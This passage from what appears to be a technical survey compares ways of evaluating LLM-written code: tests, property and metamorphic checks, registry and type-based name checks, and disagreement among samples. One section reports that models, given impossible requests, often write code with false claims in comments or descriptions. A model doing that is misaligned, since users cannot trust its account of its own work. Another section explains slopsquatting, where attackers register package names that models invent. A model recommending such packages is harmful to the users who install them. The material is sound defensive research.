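The simplest check is that the program doesn't crash. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, an early tool that looked for crashes and misuse of memory in patched programs. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled wrong. Such a check can also count an unrelated bug against a good patch. In one case, a patch fixed the bug it was meant to fix, but the program then ran into a different one.

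*Property-based testing* checks a condition that every correct output must satisfy, usually on many randomly generated inputs. For the running example, the result must be in the list, and exactly one distinct value in the list must be larger:

```python
def is_second_largest(xs, result):
    larger = {x for x in xs if x > result}
    return result in xs and len(larger) == 1
```

For `[5, 5, 3]`, candidate B returns 5. No value in the list is larger, so B fails. A and D return 3 and pass, because 5 is the only larger value. The evaluator applies the condition only to lists with at least two distinct values, so it does not penalise D for raising an error on `[5, 5]`.

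This makes large numbers of tests practical. It can take about 2,000 random lists to expose B, and the computer can check the condition on every list without anyone having to work out the answers.

A model can also make mistakes when deriving the condition from the specification. It might write that exactly two items in the list must be at least as large as the result. This condition holds for the correct result on `[4, 9, 7]`, but on `[5, 5, 3]` it accepts B and rejects A and D. A wrong condition does more damage than a wrong expected output because it applies to every input.

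*Metamorphic testing* compares a program's outputs for two related inputs. The evaluator may not know the right output for either input, but knows how the two outputs should be related. For example, repeating a number in a list should not change the second largest distinct value. B returns 2 for `[1, 2, 3]` and 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 3]`, so at least one of these outputs must be wrong. The table shows the results of applying this relation and three others to A, D, B and two more wrong programs, again using only lists with at least two distinct values.

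| Change to the list | Expected effect on the result | A and D | B | Program that returns the largest value | Program that returns the smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle it | none | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeat one of its numbers | none | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Add 10 to every number | goes up by 10 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Increase the largest number (lists without repeats) | none | pass | pass | fail | pass |

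The program that returns the smallest value passes all four checks, although it gives 1 instead of 2 for `[1, 2, 3]`. The property-based check rejects it because two values in that list are larger than 1. Relations between outputs are most useful when nobody can state such a complete condition, as with software that calculates something not yet known.

Properties can also be too weak or too strict. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only the order of the result would accept a function that also rearranges the original list. If the items are records sorted by one field, a test that requires a particular order for records with equal values in that field would reject correct functions, unless the specification requires that order.

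## Checking that the names in the code exist

A test needs an oracle, because somebody has to decide what the program should do, but checking names needs only a list of what exists. Whether Python's `heapq` library has a function called `nth_largest`, for example, doesn't depend on the task. Code that passes such a check is often called "hallucination-free", but researchers disagree about what a hallucination is.

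### What counts as a hallucination

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, use "hallucination" for almost any fault. Their categories cover code that breaks the rules of the language, stops with an error, runs but does the wrong thing, or is insecure or hard to maintain. Missing a special case counts, so candidate B contains a hallucination even though every name in it exists. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) also used a broad definition and found that models were especially prone to hallucinations that conflict with the user's requirements. Under these definitions, "hallucination-free" means little more than "correct", so the evaluator still needs tests or a reviewer.

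In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) count as hallucinations only names that do not exist in a library's documentation. They gave two models 51 pieces of Android code that used outdated functions and asked the models to rewrite the code with the replacement functions.

| Model | Faulty results | Results with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 32 of 51 (63%) | 26 of 51 (51%) |
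| Codestral (22B) | 36 of 51 (71%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |

Codestral looks worse than Qwen if every fault counts as a hallucination, but better if only invented names count. Neither gap is large enough to rank the models with confidence. The four candidates have a hallucination rate of 2/4 under the broad definition and 1/4 under the narrow one, which is the only one that automatic name checks can measure.

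### Looking up packages in a registry

Most programs use *packages*, bundles of code that other people have published. A *registry* is a public catalogue of packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes the usual check. It parses the code, collects the names in the import statements, drops the modules that come with Python, and looks up the rest on PyPI. PyPI returns the status code 200 if it has a package with that name and 404 if it doesn't, and the check flags every name that gets a 404.

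Candidate C passes because the example's only import, `heapq`, comes with Python, and the check doesn't cover the function that C calls from it.

Dropping Python's standard modules matters because PyPI does not list them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier evaluations counted standard modules such as `os`, `math` and `json` as hallucinated packages. This mistake raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points for the small models they tested.

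A checker can also collect the wrong names. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a tool that asks a model for code and tries again if it finds a suspicious package. The first version searched the whole reply for text that looked like an import, so it picked up words such as "github" and "python" from ordinary sentences. It failed on 55 of 70 prompts (79%), meaning it ran out of attempts. A version that searched only the code failed on 33 of 58 (57%). After they updated some software and added a table of packages whose import names differ from their registry names, it failed on 18 of 60 (30%). The sets of prompts overlapped but were not identical, so these figures show only roughly how much effect each change had.

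In Python, the name used to install a package can differ from the name used to import it, which is a common source of false alarms. A programmer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`, and installs `Pillow` but writes `import PIL`. Hillah and colleagues had six models write 1,134 programs for tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that makes heavy use of libraries. The only imports missing from PyPI were `cv2` and `dateutil`, which both belong to real packages. After matching import names to package names with a table of 15 pairs, they found no invented packages.

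A company's private packages aren't on PyPI, so correct code that uses them will fail the lookup unless the evaluator also searches the company's own registry.

Checking against an out-of-date package list causes more real packages to be flagged as invented. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, compared models' output with package lists from 2025, then rechecked 2,464 apparently invented names on the live registries. Of these, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them.

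These mistakes are hard to notice if the evaluator also uses a lookup to decide which names are truly invented. Hillah and colleagues point out that a detector using the same lookup as the answer key will, by definition, agree with it perfectly.

### Checking functions against documentation and types

To catch candidate C, the evaluator has to check functions as well as packages. Tileria and colleagues built a tool that does this for Android code. It turns the official specification into a list of classes, constants and methods, with each method's return type. It then checks the code from left to right. For `f.g().h()`, it finds the type of `f`, checks that this type has a method `g`, and uses the type that `g` returns to check `h`.

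Following the types matters because code can use a real name on an object that doesn't have it. In one example, a model's code for configuring audio used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist. It also called the method `setStreamType` on an object that has no such method, although another Android class does. Searching the documentation for the name alone would have missed the second mistake.

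The tool detected 73% of the hallucinations in Qwen's code and 90% of those in Codestral's, with no false alarms. GPT-5-mini, asked to look for the same faults, detected 67% and 56% respectively, and between a third and a half of its alarms were false. The tool missed some calls that passed the wrong types of argument to real methods. A similar check would flag candidate C's call to `nth_largest`, because the documentation for `heapq` lists `nlargest` but not `nth_largest`.

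Type checkers such as Pyright and Mypy apply the same idea to Python. They read a program without running it, work out the type of each expression, and report names that the type lacks. Both can report that `heapq` has no `nth_largest`. Pyright checks functions without type hints by default, but Mypy has traditionally skipped their bodies unless the user turns on an option. Candidate C has no type hints, so a clean report from Mypy could mean that it had skipped the faulty line.

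Pyright still can't check an object's methods without the object's type. If C had called `xs.second_largest()`, Pyright could not have checked the name, because the code doesn't specify the type of `xs`. Declaring `xs` as a list of integers would fix this.

Any test would catch candidate C, since it crashes on every input. A type checker is more useful when the invented name is on a line that the tests never run. Suppose candidate D raised an undefined `TooFewValuesError` instead of `ValueError`. It would still pass the original two tests, because both lists have enough values, but Pyright would report the name.

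Some names exist only once the program is running. In pandas, a Python library for tables of data, `df.price` is valid if the table `df` has a column called "price", which may depend on the file the user loads. A checker that has only the library's code must either reject `df.price` or accept any name after `df`. If it accepts any name, it will also accept `df.remove_nulls()`, an invented method that Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) give as a typical hallucination in *DELULU*. They also note that many Python functions accept arbitrary named parameters. An invented parameter passed to such a function may cause no error even when the program runs.

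Whether a name exists can also depend on the version. `itertools.batched` was added in Python 3.12, so a check against the 3.11 documentation would reject code that works on 3.12, while a check against the 3.12 documentation would miss code that crashes on 3.11. The evaluator has to check against the version that will run the program.

### Restricting the model while it writes

Another approach is to stop the model from writing an invented name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for installation commands such as `pip install`. A model writes one token at a time. When it reaches the package name, the tool blocks every token that could not lead to a name on an approved list, and lets the model finish only when the name is complete.

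One of their examples is the invented package name `google-protobuf`. Python programs import `google.protobuf`, so a model may produce that name, but the package is called `protobuf`. The tool would allow `google-`, because real packages begin that way, and then block any continuation that could end only in the invented name. The model may therefore name a different Google package that the user does not need.

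The method reduced the rate of invented packages to zero for all five models tested and added only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response. The zero is guaranteed because the method restricts package names to the same list used to measure the rate. Giving a model information about real packages in the prompt is less effective. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier result where this lowered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's rate from 16.14% to 12.24%.

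A model can also lower its rate of invented names by recommending irrelevant packages or none at all, so Djire and colleagues added a score for usefulness. They had a model write a task from a real package's description, then gave the tested model credit for recommending that package or others with similar descriptions, so an empty answer scores zero.

PackMonitor would not affect candidate C, which contains no installation command. A similar restriction could apply to functions, so that after `heapq.` the model could write only names that exist in the library. Suppose it chose `nlargest` and left the rest of the line unchanged:

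```python
return heapq.nlargest(2, set(xs))
```

This returns the two largest values instead of the second largest. For the list 1, 2, 3, it would return the list 3, 2 instead of the number 2. The program would no longer crash and every name in it would exist, but its output would still be wrong.

### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement, covering 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Liu and colleagues give the study's overall figure as 19.7%.

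Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and looked up the names in November, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if no lookup found it, or if its package first appeared after the model had generated the name.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Responses with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
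| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per response. It gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and a response without code cannot contain an invented package.

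DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the commercial models, so the large gap of 2024 has closed. Commercial models show less sign of progress. Churilov's earlier method, which was closer to the 2024 one, gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1% for the same five models. Removing false alarms lowered every rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were correct import names that differed from the package's name. Models released since April may do better.

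These rates depend heavily on the prompts. In Churilov's study, questions from the programming site Stack Overflow led to fewer invented packages than questions written by a language model. Hillah and colleagues found no invented packages in 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks. They also wrote 100 prompts that named obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 (41%) of the 600 resulting programs imported a package that did not exist.

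Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, examined real conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,984 different Python modules in ChatGPT's code, 285 (14.4%) were invented. When five newer models answered some of the same prompts, 47 of 403 modules (11.7%) were invented. These percentages count each name once, however often it appears. Each invented module appeared fewer than 50 times, while some real ones appeared in hundreds of pieces of code, so invented modules would make up much less than 14.4% of all mentions.

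### When an attacker registers an invented name

A registry lookup shows that somebody has published a package under a name, but not that the package is safe or works as the generated code requires. Spracklen and colleagues explain that an attacker can ask a model for code, note the packages it invents, and publish malicious software under those names, an attack known as *slopsquatting*. The lookup then returns 200 instead of 404, although the generated code has not changed, and a user who installs the package runs the attacker's software.

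Registering invented package names is a practical attack because models often repeat them. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen's team reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages ten times each, and 43% of the invented packages came back every time. In Churilov's study, all five models invented the same 104 names. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

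Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado. Models had repeatedly told users to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people who followed a model's advice was probably smaller.

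Attackers do not seem to register most invented names. Of the 2,282 that Churilov recorded, 25 (about 1%) had become real packages within six months, and at least one of these had contained malware. Only looking up the names after six months would have counted all 25 as genuine, so Churilov also checked when each package was created. Older packages can be dangerous too, since the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

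The list of 104 shared names was public by mistake for most of that period, which might have helped attackers. One of those names was registered, compared with 24 of the other 2,178, or about 1% of each group. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect from publication.

Private packages carry a related risk. Churilov cites a 2021 demonstration by the security researcher Alex Birsan, who showed that if an outsider publishes a package under the name of a company's private package, a package manager may silently install the outsider's. Finding a private package's name on PyPI could therefore be a warning sign.

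Some tools therefore check a package's history as well as its name. Hillah and colleagues flag packages that are less than six months old and list no author, among other signs. This check flagged ten programs that the ordinary lookup had missed, all because of the same two packages. The researchers do not claim that either package is malicious, and many legitimate new projects would show the same signs. The tool gives such packages a 30% probability of being a problem, which the researchers set by judgement, not measurement.

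About half of the 179 flags raised by Raj and Sahu's tool were for names that did exist on PyPI, which the researchers describe as suspicious lookalikes. But 36 of those roughly 90 flags were for `pil`, and `import PIL` is the correct way to use the package Pillow. The tool consults its table of import names only when PyPI returns 404. If it always trusted the table, an attacker could register `cv2` and the tool would approve the package because the table maps `cv2` to `opencv-python`. This precaution lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

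A company can avoid much of the problem by allowing only packages that it has already reviewed. PackMonitor can use such a list in place of the full registry, but the check will then reject every good package that the company has not yet reviewed.

### A benchmark of invented names

Erfanian and colleagues built the DELULU benchmark to test whether models invent names when they fill a gap in existing code. They took real code from GitHub and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 change one name in the missing part to create a plausible mistake. The name could belong to a method, parameter, variable or import. They kept the pairs of original and altered code that misled at least one of four models acting as reviewers.

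They then ran both versions. The original had to run without errors, and the altered version had to stop with the error its type of mistake should cause. Candidate C, for instance, would have to produce an `AttributeError`, Python's error for a name that a module or object does not have. Three experts reviewed the remaining pairs. The final benchmark has 1,951 pairs in seven programming languages.

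Running the code makes the labels reliable, but the benchmark's *hallucination rate* is based on text similarity. It is the share of a model's answers that are more similar to the altered version than to the original. Calculating it requires a reference solution and a prepared mistake, so an evaluator without them cannot use it on new code.

The rate can also miss invented names. Suppose the original code is `heapq.nlargest(2, set(xs))[1]` and the altered version replaces `nlargest` with `nth_largest`. A model that writes `heapq.largest(2, set(xs))[1]` has invented a function, but its answer is closer to the original than to the altered version, so the answer does not count as a hallucination. Running the line would expose the mistake without any reference.

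A model can have a low hallucination rate and still write code that fails. The best of the 11 models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had a hallucination rate of 1.0%, but 15.5% of its answers failed when run. StarCoder2-15B had the lowest hallucination rate, 0.7%, but only 37.2% of its answers passed.

The pairs are more useful for testing a detector, because they include both correct and incorrect code with known labels. Erfanian and colleagues asked eight models to judge each version separately. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.5, wrongly accepted about 6% of the altered versions and wrongly rejected about 2% of the originals. It judged both versions correctly for 98.1% of the pairs with an undefined variable, but only 83.4% of those with an invented import. One such import is `from sklearn.neural import DeepClassifier`. The library `sklearn` is real, so a check that looks up only the package would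 also miss the mistake, but the import would fail if someone ran it with the library installed.

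## What code without invented names can still get wrong

Code can be wrong even if every name in it exists. Candidate B calls only `sorted`, which comes with Python, so it passes any name check. But it is wrong on lists such as `[5, 5, 3]` because it doesn't remove repeats, and a name check can't detect a missing step.

### How many failures static tools catch

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested three static tools, which inspect code without running it. Two were the type checkers Mypy and Pyright. The third was a grammar, a set of rules they generated from library documentation to accept only documented calls. For comparison, they asked the model o3-mini whether each program would run. Six models wrote the programs for tasks from DS-1000, Odex and BigCodeBench, three Python benchmarks whose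 tasks require libraries.

The researchers counted a *library hallucination* when a program stopped because of a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a wrong type. This definition covers more than invented names, since a real function can also receive the wrong type of data. They also report results for "all errors", which appear to be programs that stopped with an error of any kind, since the count they give for BigCodeBench (1,171) matches the number that failed to run. Neither group includes programs like B, which finish but return a wrong answer.

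According to the paper's summary, static tools caught 16–70% of all errors and 14–85% of library hallucinations. Both ranges are for Pyright, which usually did best, on code from four of the models. In the full results, Pyright exceeded the 70% figure, catching 82% of all errors in GPT-4's programs for Odex. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| GPT-4's programs | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
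|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that stopped with an error | 23.2% | 43.0% | 20.4% |
| Share of those errors that Pyright caught | 62% | 82% | 20% |
| Share of library hallucinations that Pyright caught | 84% | 71% | 24% |
| Share of flagged programs that had an error (precision) | 50% | 43% | 34% |

The 82% overstates how well Pyright detects failures, because Pyright flagged about four in five of all the Odex programs. Of those it flagged, 43% had stopped with an error, the same share as among all the programs, so flagging programs at random would have been just as precise.

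Across the four models and three benchmarks, Pyright's precision against all errors ranged from 28% to 95%. The 95% was for Granite, a small IBM model, on DS-1000, where two-thirds of its programs failed anyway. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also report 100% precision for library hallucinations, but this figure must leave out flags on programs that ran without trouble.

On BigCodeBench, o3-mini raised fewer false alarms than Pyright but missed more errors. For code from Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 56–64% of the programs it flagged had an error, compared with 28–34% for Pyright. It caught 11–16% of the errors, while Pyright caught 16–20%. The grammar caught at most 15% of errors on any benchmark.

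To estimate how much static tools could improve, the researchers inspected 200 library hallucinations from each benchmark by hand. They judged that an ideal static tool could find 77% of the sample from DS-1000, 70.5% from Odex and 48.5% from BigCodeBench. Mypy or Pyright had flagged 56.7%, 19.0% and 23.0% of the three samples, but for the right reason in only 37.6%, 4.0% and 10.0%.

Some of the cases beyond the ceiling were mainly the fault of the task description, not the model. BigCodeBench descriptions often mention a "dataset" without giving its type. A model might write code for a pandas table, and the test might supply a NumPy array. The program stops because the array lacks a method that the table has, and this counts as a hallucination although the method is real. In the BigCodeBench sample, the researchers traced about a third of the cases to ambiguous descriptions like this one.

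### Fixing the names without fixing the program

Removing the invented names from a program may leave other mistakes in place. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to repair programs that had stopped with an error, and gave it the error. For GPT-4's programs on DS-1000, the rate of library hallucinations fell from 8.1% to 1.9%, and the share of programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%. The share that passed the tests rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%, because most of the repaired programs now gave a wrong answer instead of crashing.

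Repair helped more on Odex, where GPT-4's pass rate rose from 35.2% to 43.2%. Many of those programs had failed only because of the crash.

The researchers also used the grammar to restrict what Granite could write, much as PackMonitor does for package names. On DS-1000, the rate of library hallucinations fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%. An evaluator who checked only the names would have recorded an improvement. The pass rate fell partly because the grammar blocks correct calls that the documentation leaves out.

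In one of their examples, the task is to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart with a line to each data point. Without the restriction, the model passed `plt.stem` the parameter `use_line_collection`. The researchers class this parameter as imaginary, but it existed until the charting library Matplotlib removed it in version 3.8. With the restriction, the model used `linefmt`, `markerfmt` and `basefmt`, which all still exist. These set the style of the lines and markers, but nothing in the new code makes the plot horizontal. Matplotlib's `orientation` parameter does that, and neither piece of code used it.

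The six models in this study are old (Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) or small (three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters). Newer models often work as agents that run their own code and fix the crashes, so fewer of their remaining mistakes should involve invented names. In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 200 tasks from a national computing exam in China, which ask for changes to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Codex, using GPT-5.5, wrote code that ran on 99% of the tasks but earned only 68.8% of the points. Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, wrote code that ran on 98% of the tasks and earned 53.0% of the points.

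Lv and colleagues attributed 7.9% of Codex's weighted losses to code that failed to run and 89.7% to code that performed the right operation but got a detail wrong, such as a colour, a style or an animation setting. When Opus 4.7 had to write its code in one attempt without running it, failures to run caused 51.8% of the losses. In one Excel task, every formula in its output was right, but it lost 13 points out of 100 because the chart had the wrong properties. The classification is approximate and may overstate Codex's share of wrong details.

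*VoxelCodeBench* (2026) is an exception to this pattern. In this benchmark, models write code to build 3D objects with a specialised library. GPT-5 had an error rate of 0.8%, and nearly all its errors were invented names. But the researchers classified errors from execution logs, which might not show that a program ran but built the wrong object.

In *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests programs for large optimisation problems, the largest group of errors for Claude Opus 4.6 (39.1%) was missing or wrong constraints. For example, a program that plans deliveries might leave out truck capacity, which is the same kind of fault as in candidate B. For Claude Fable 5, the largest group (32.0%) was implementation errors, which include undefined variables that a name check could catch.

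### A real function used for the wrong purpose

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) distinguishes errors from hallucinations differently from Miranda-Pena and colleagues. It defines a *code error* as a defect in a program that relies only on things that exist, for a task that is possible. A *code hallucination* introduces something that does not exist or makes a claim that cannot be true. The paper's test is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on.

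Under this definition, Candidate B contains an error, because the debugger only has to remove the repeated values before sorting. Candidate C contains a hallucination, because the debugger has to replace `heapq.nth_largest`, which no debugging can make work.

A real function that does the wrong job is harder to classify. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) call this *intent misuse*. In one of their examples, a program has to find the point farthest from a reference point, so it needs the length of the vector from the reference point to each of the others. The model instead chose `np.abs`, which removes the minus sign from each number in the vector. For (3, −4), it returns (3, 4) instead of the length, 5.

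Zhuo and colleagues hid the names of functions in real code and asked three code-completion tools to fill them in. They inspected samples of the answers that differed from the original. In Python, 24–30% of these answers were real functions with the wrong purpose, and 29–41% were invented functions. Most of the rest were acceptable alternatives or had missing or unnecessary parts. A check that caught every invented function would have missed the real functions with the wrong purpose, which were nearly as common. The tools date from about 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

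Dasu and colleagues classify intent misuse as an error if the chosen function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model's output misstates what the function does. The same code can therefore be classified either way. Suppose candidate C called the real function `heapq.nlargest(2, set(xs))`, which returns the two largest values instead of the second largest. Adding the false comment "nlargest returns the second largest value" would make it a hallucination. With or without the comment, the code would pass a name check and fail each of the original tests.

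The same thing can happen with whole packages. One model in the study, MiniMax-M2.7, recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has a package with that name, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. The recommendation would pass a registry check, and the user would discover the mistake only when trying to open a file.

### Requests that no program can satisfy

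To test what models do when a request is impossible, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 such requests across six programming languages. Some require something that contradicts a mathematical result, some name a package or feature that does not exist, and the rest include misspelled package names and altered versions of classic problems. Another 91 requests, the controls, differ only slightly from the impossible ones but can be solved. For example, a control might name a real package instead of the invented one.

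Seventeen open-weight models, with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters, received all 361 requests. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. On the impossible requests, the models answered with hallucinated code 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that used the correct spelling of a misspelled package. The models refused only one of the 1,547 control requests, so they were not refusing too much.

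Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. For theoretically impossible requests, the rate fell from 84% in the group of smallest models to 32% in the group of largest. For requests involving packages and features that do not exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The researchers designed these requests as traps, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models hallucinate on ordinary coding tasks.

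Of the 2,542 hallucinated responses, including 70 on the controls, 47% contained code that would fail because it installed, imported or called something that does not exist. Another 43% contained code that would compile and run, with false claims only in its names, comments or accompanying text. The remaining 10% had invalid syntax or no code. Opus 4.6 also classified the responses into these groups, and it matched human labels in 29 of 30 cases.

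One request is for a C++ program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory regardless of how many there are. No program can do this. A model could write a program that stores every item and describe it as using constant memory. All the names in the code would exist and the counts would be right, so the program would pass ordinary tests. Only a test that measured memory use, or a reader who knew the task was impossible, would reveal that the description was false.

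An invented name can also appear in the description instead of the code. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the model wrote ordinary, working code and attached the fictional name to it. The user may still get a useful program, so the 43% is not a rate of wrong output, but it does show that a check of the code alone can miss a large share of what models make up.

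### The two checks side by side

Suppose the user adds "or `None` if there is no such value" to the specification of the running example, which makes candidate D wrong because it raises an error. A model then writes candidate E:

```python
import warnings

def candidate_e(xs):
    try:
        return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
    except IndexError:
        warnings.warn_once("no second value")
        return None
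```

E calls `warnings.warn_once`, but Python's `warnings` library has `warn` and no `warn_once`. The original tests, `[1, 2, 3]` and `[4, 9, 7]`, never reach that line, so E passes both. On `[5, 5]`, E reaches the call and raises an error instead of returning `None`. Pyright would report the invented name without running the code.

| | Every name exists | A name does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | A (right), B and D (wrong) | E (wrong) |
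| Fails a test | C with `nlargest` in place of `nth_largest` (wrong) | C (wrong) |

The top-left cell also includes wrong code from real projects, such as the unchanged FFmpeg code that passed the test suite in the study by Chong and colleagues. Correct code can fall into any of the four cells, since a test may be too strict and a list of packages may be out of date.

Mistakes like E's are plausible because tests often skip the code that handles errors. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of real projects on changes that coding agents wrote and the projects accepted. In Python, the tests never ran 81.0% of the lines that agents added in error-handling blocks. They also missed 73.6% of added method calls, so error handling was only somewhat worse than the rest, and an invented name could go undetected almost anywhere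 in projects like these.

The Java figure for error-handling blocks was 86.0%, but it comes from only 43 lines. It also matters less here, because the Java compiler normally rejects a call to a method that does not exist, even if no test runs the call.

Tests may skip error handling even in code they run often. In the test suites that *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examined, half of the methods that ever raised an error did so in at most 10% of their calls.

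Requiring a program to pass both checks reduces false acceptance. Of the five wrong programs in the table, three pass the tests (B, D and E) and three pass the name check (B, D and C with `nlargest`), but only B and D pass both. The false acceptance rate α therefore falls from 3/5 to 2/5. These figures depend on the examples chosen, but adding a second check can never raise α. It can raise the false rejection rate β, because a correct program can fail either check.

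The name check is most useful when the tests leave much of the code unrun, as with E. The evaluator can also use it to reject a program before having any tests or deciding whether the code is safe to run.

Tests add far more to a name check, because they examine what the program does. In the study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, 79.6% of GPT-4's programs for BigCodeBench ran without an error, but only 46.0% passed the tests. A perfect crash predictor would have accepted all of the 79.6%. Reporting that figure as the true success rate *q* would probably have overstated *q* by a wide margin, although some of the programs that failed the tests may have been correct.

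## Comparing several programs written for the same task

An evaluator who has no tests can ask the model for several programs and run them all on the same inputs. If candidate A returns 3 for the list `[5, 5, 3]` and candidate B returns 5, the evaluator can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the right answer. This comparison needs only inputs, whereas CodeT also relies on generated expected outputs, which may be wrong.

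### Incoherence and error

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's *incoherence* on a task as the probability that two programs it generates independently give different outputs on a randomly drawn input. The model's *error* is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output on a randomly drawn input. Unlike error, incoherence can be measured without an oracle.

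They prove that incoherence is at most twice the error. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct output for an input *x*, and let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the two programs. If *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) differ, they cannot both equal *f*(*x*), so at least one program is wrong on *x*. Therefore

```
incoherence = P( g1(x) ≠ g2(x) )
            ≤ P( g1(x) ≠ f(x)  or  g2(x) ≠ f(x) )
            ≤ P( g1(x) ≠ f(x) ) + P( g2(x) ≠ f(x) )
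            = 2 × error
```

The last line holds because both programs come from the same model and so have the same chance of being wrong. The error is therefore at least half the incoherence.

Suppose a model writes program A, which is correct, 70% of the time and program B, which is wrong on 10% of inputs, 30% of the time. Two independent samples include one of each with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and A and B disagree on 10% of inputs, so the incoherence is 0.042. The evaluator can conclude that the error is at least half of this, or 0.021. The actual error is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

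| Share of A | Share of B | Incoherence | Minimum error it implies | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.07 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Incoherence does not set an upper limit on the error. A model that always writes program B has zero incoherence even if B is wrong, and so does a model that always writes program A, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the two. If a model writes both programs, the evaluator cannot tell from the incoherence which one it writes more often.

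The same argument works for whole programs. The probability that two programs differ on at least one input is at most 2(1 − *q*), where 1 − *q* is the share of wrong programs. In the second row of the table, that probability is 0.42, so at least 21% of the programs must be wrong. But no general procedure can decide whether two programs differ on some input, so in practice evaluators estimate the probability that they differ on a random input.

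### How many errors disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers produced 1,000 variants of the benchmark's test inputs by type-aware mutation, the method EvalPlus uses. For each variant, they drew two of the ten programs at random and compared their outputs. A draw can pick the same program twice, which makes the estimate of incoherence about a tenth too low. They used the reference solutions only to measure the error, which they then compared with incoherence.

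| Average over 16 models | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 10.5% | 30.1% |
| Incoherence | 5.6% | 12.0% |
| Share of tasks with an error on which the programs also disagreed | 66% | 69% |
| Error on tasks where the programs never disagreed | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Disagreement among the programs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made mistakes. Agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error. On MBPP, programs that never disagreed still gave a wrong output almost one time in five, although some of these outputs may have been marked wrong only because the task description was vague.

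The detection rate also varied widely between models. In the extended version of the paper, Valentin and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus had the lowest error on HumanEval, but disagreement between programs revealed only 28% and 30% of their faulty tasks. It revealed 92% of the faulty tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest error. However, DeepSeek-Coder R1 had the third-lowest error and a detection rate of 75%, so a low error does not always mean a low detection rate.

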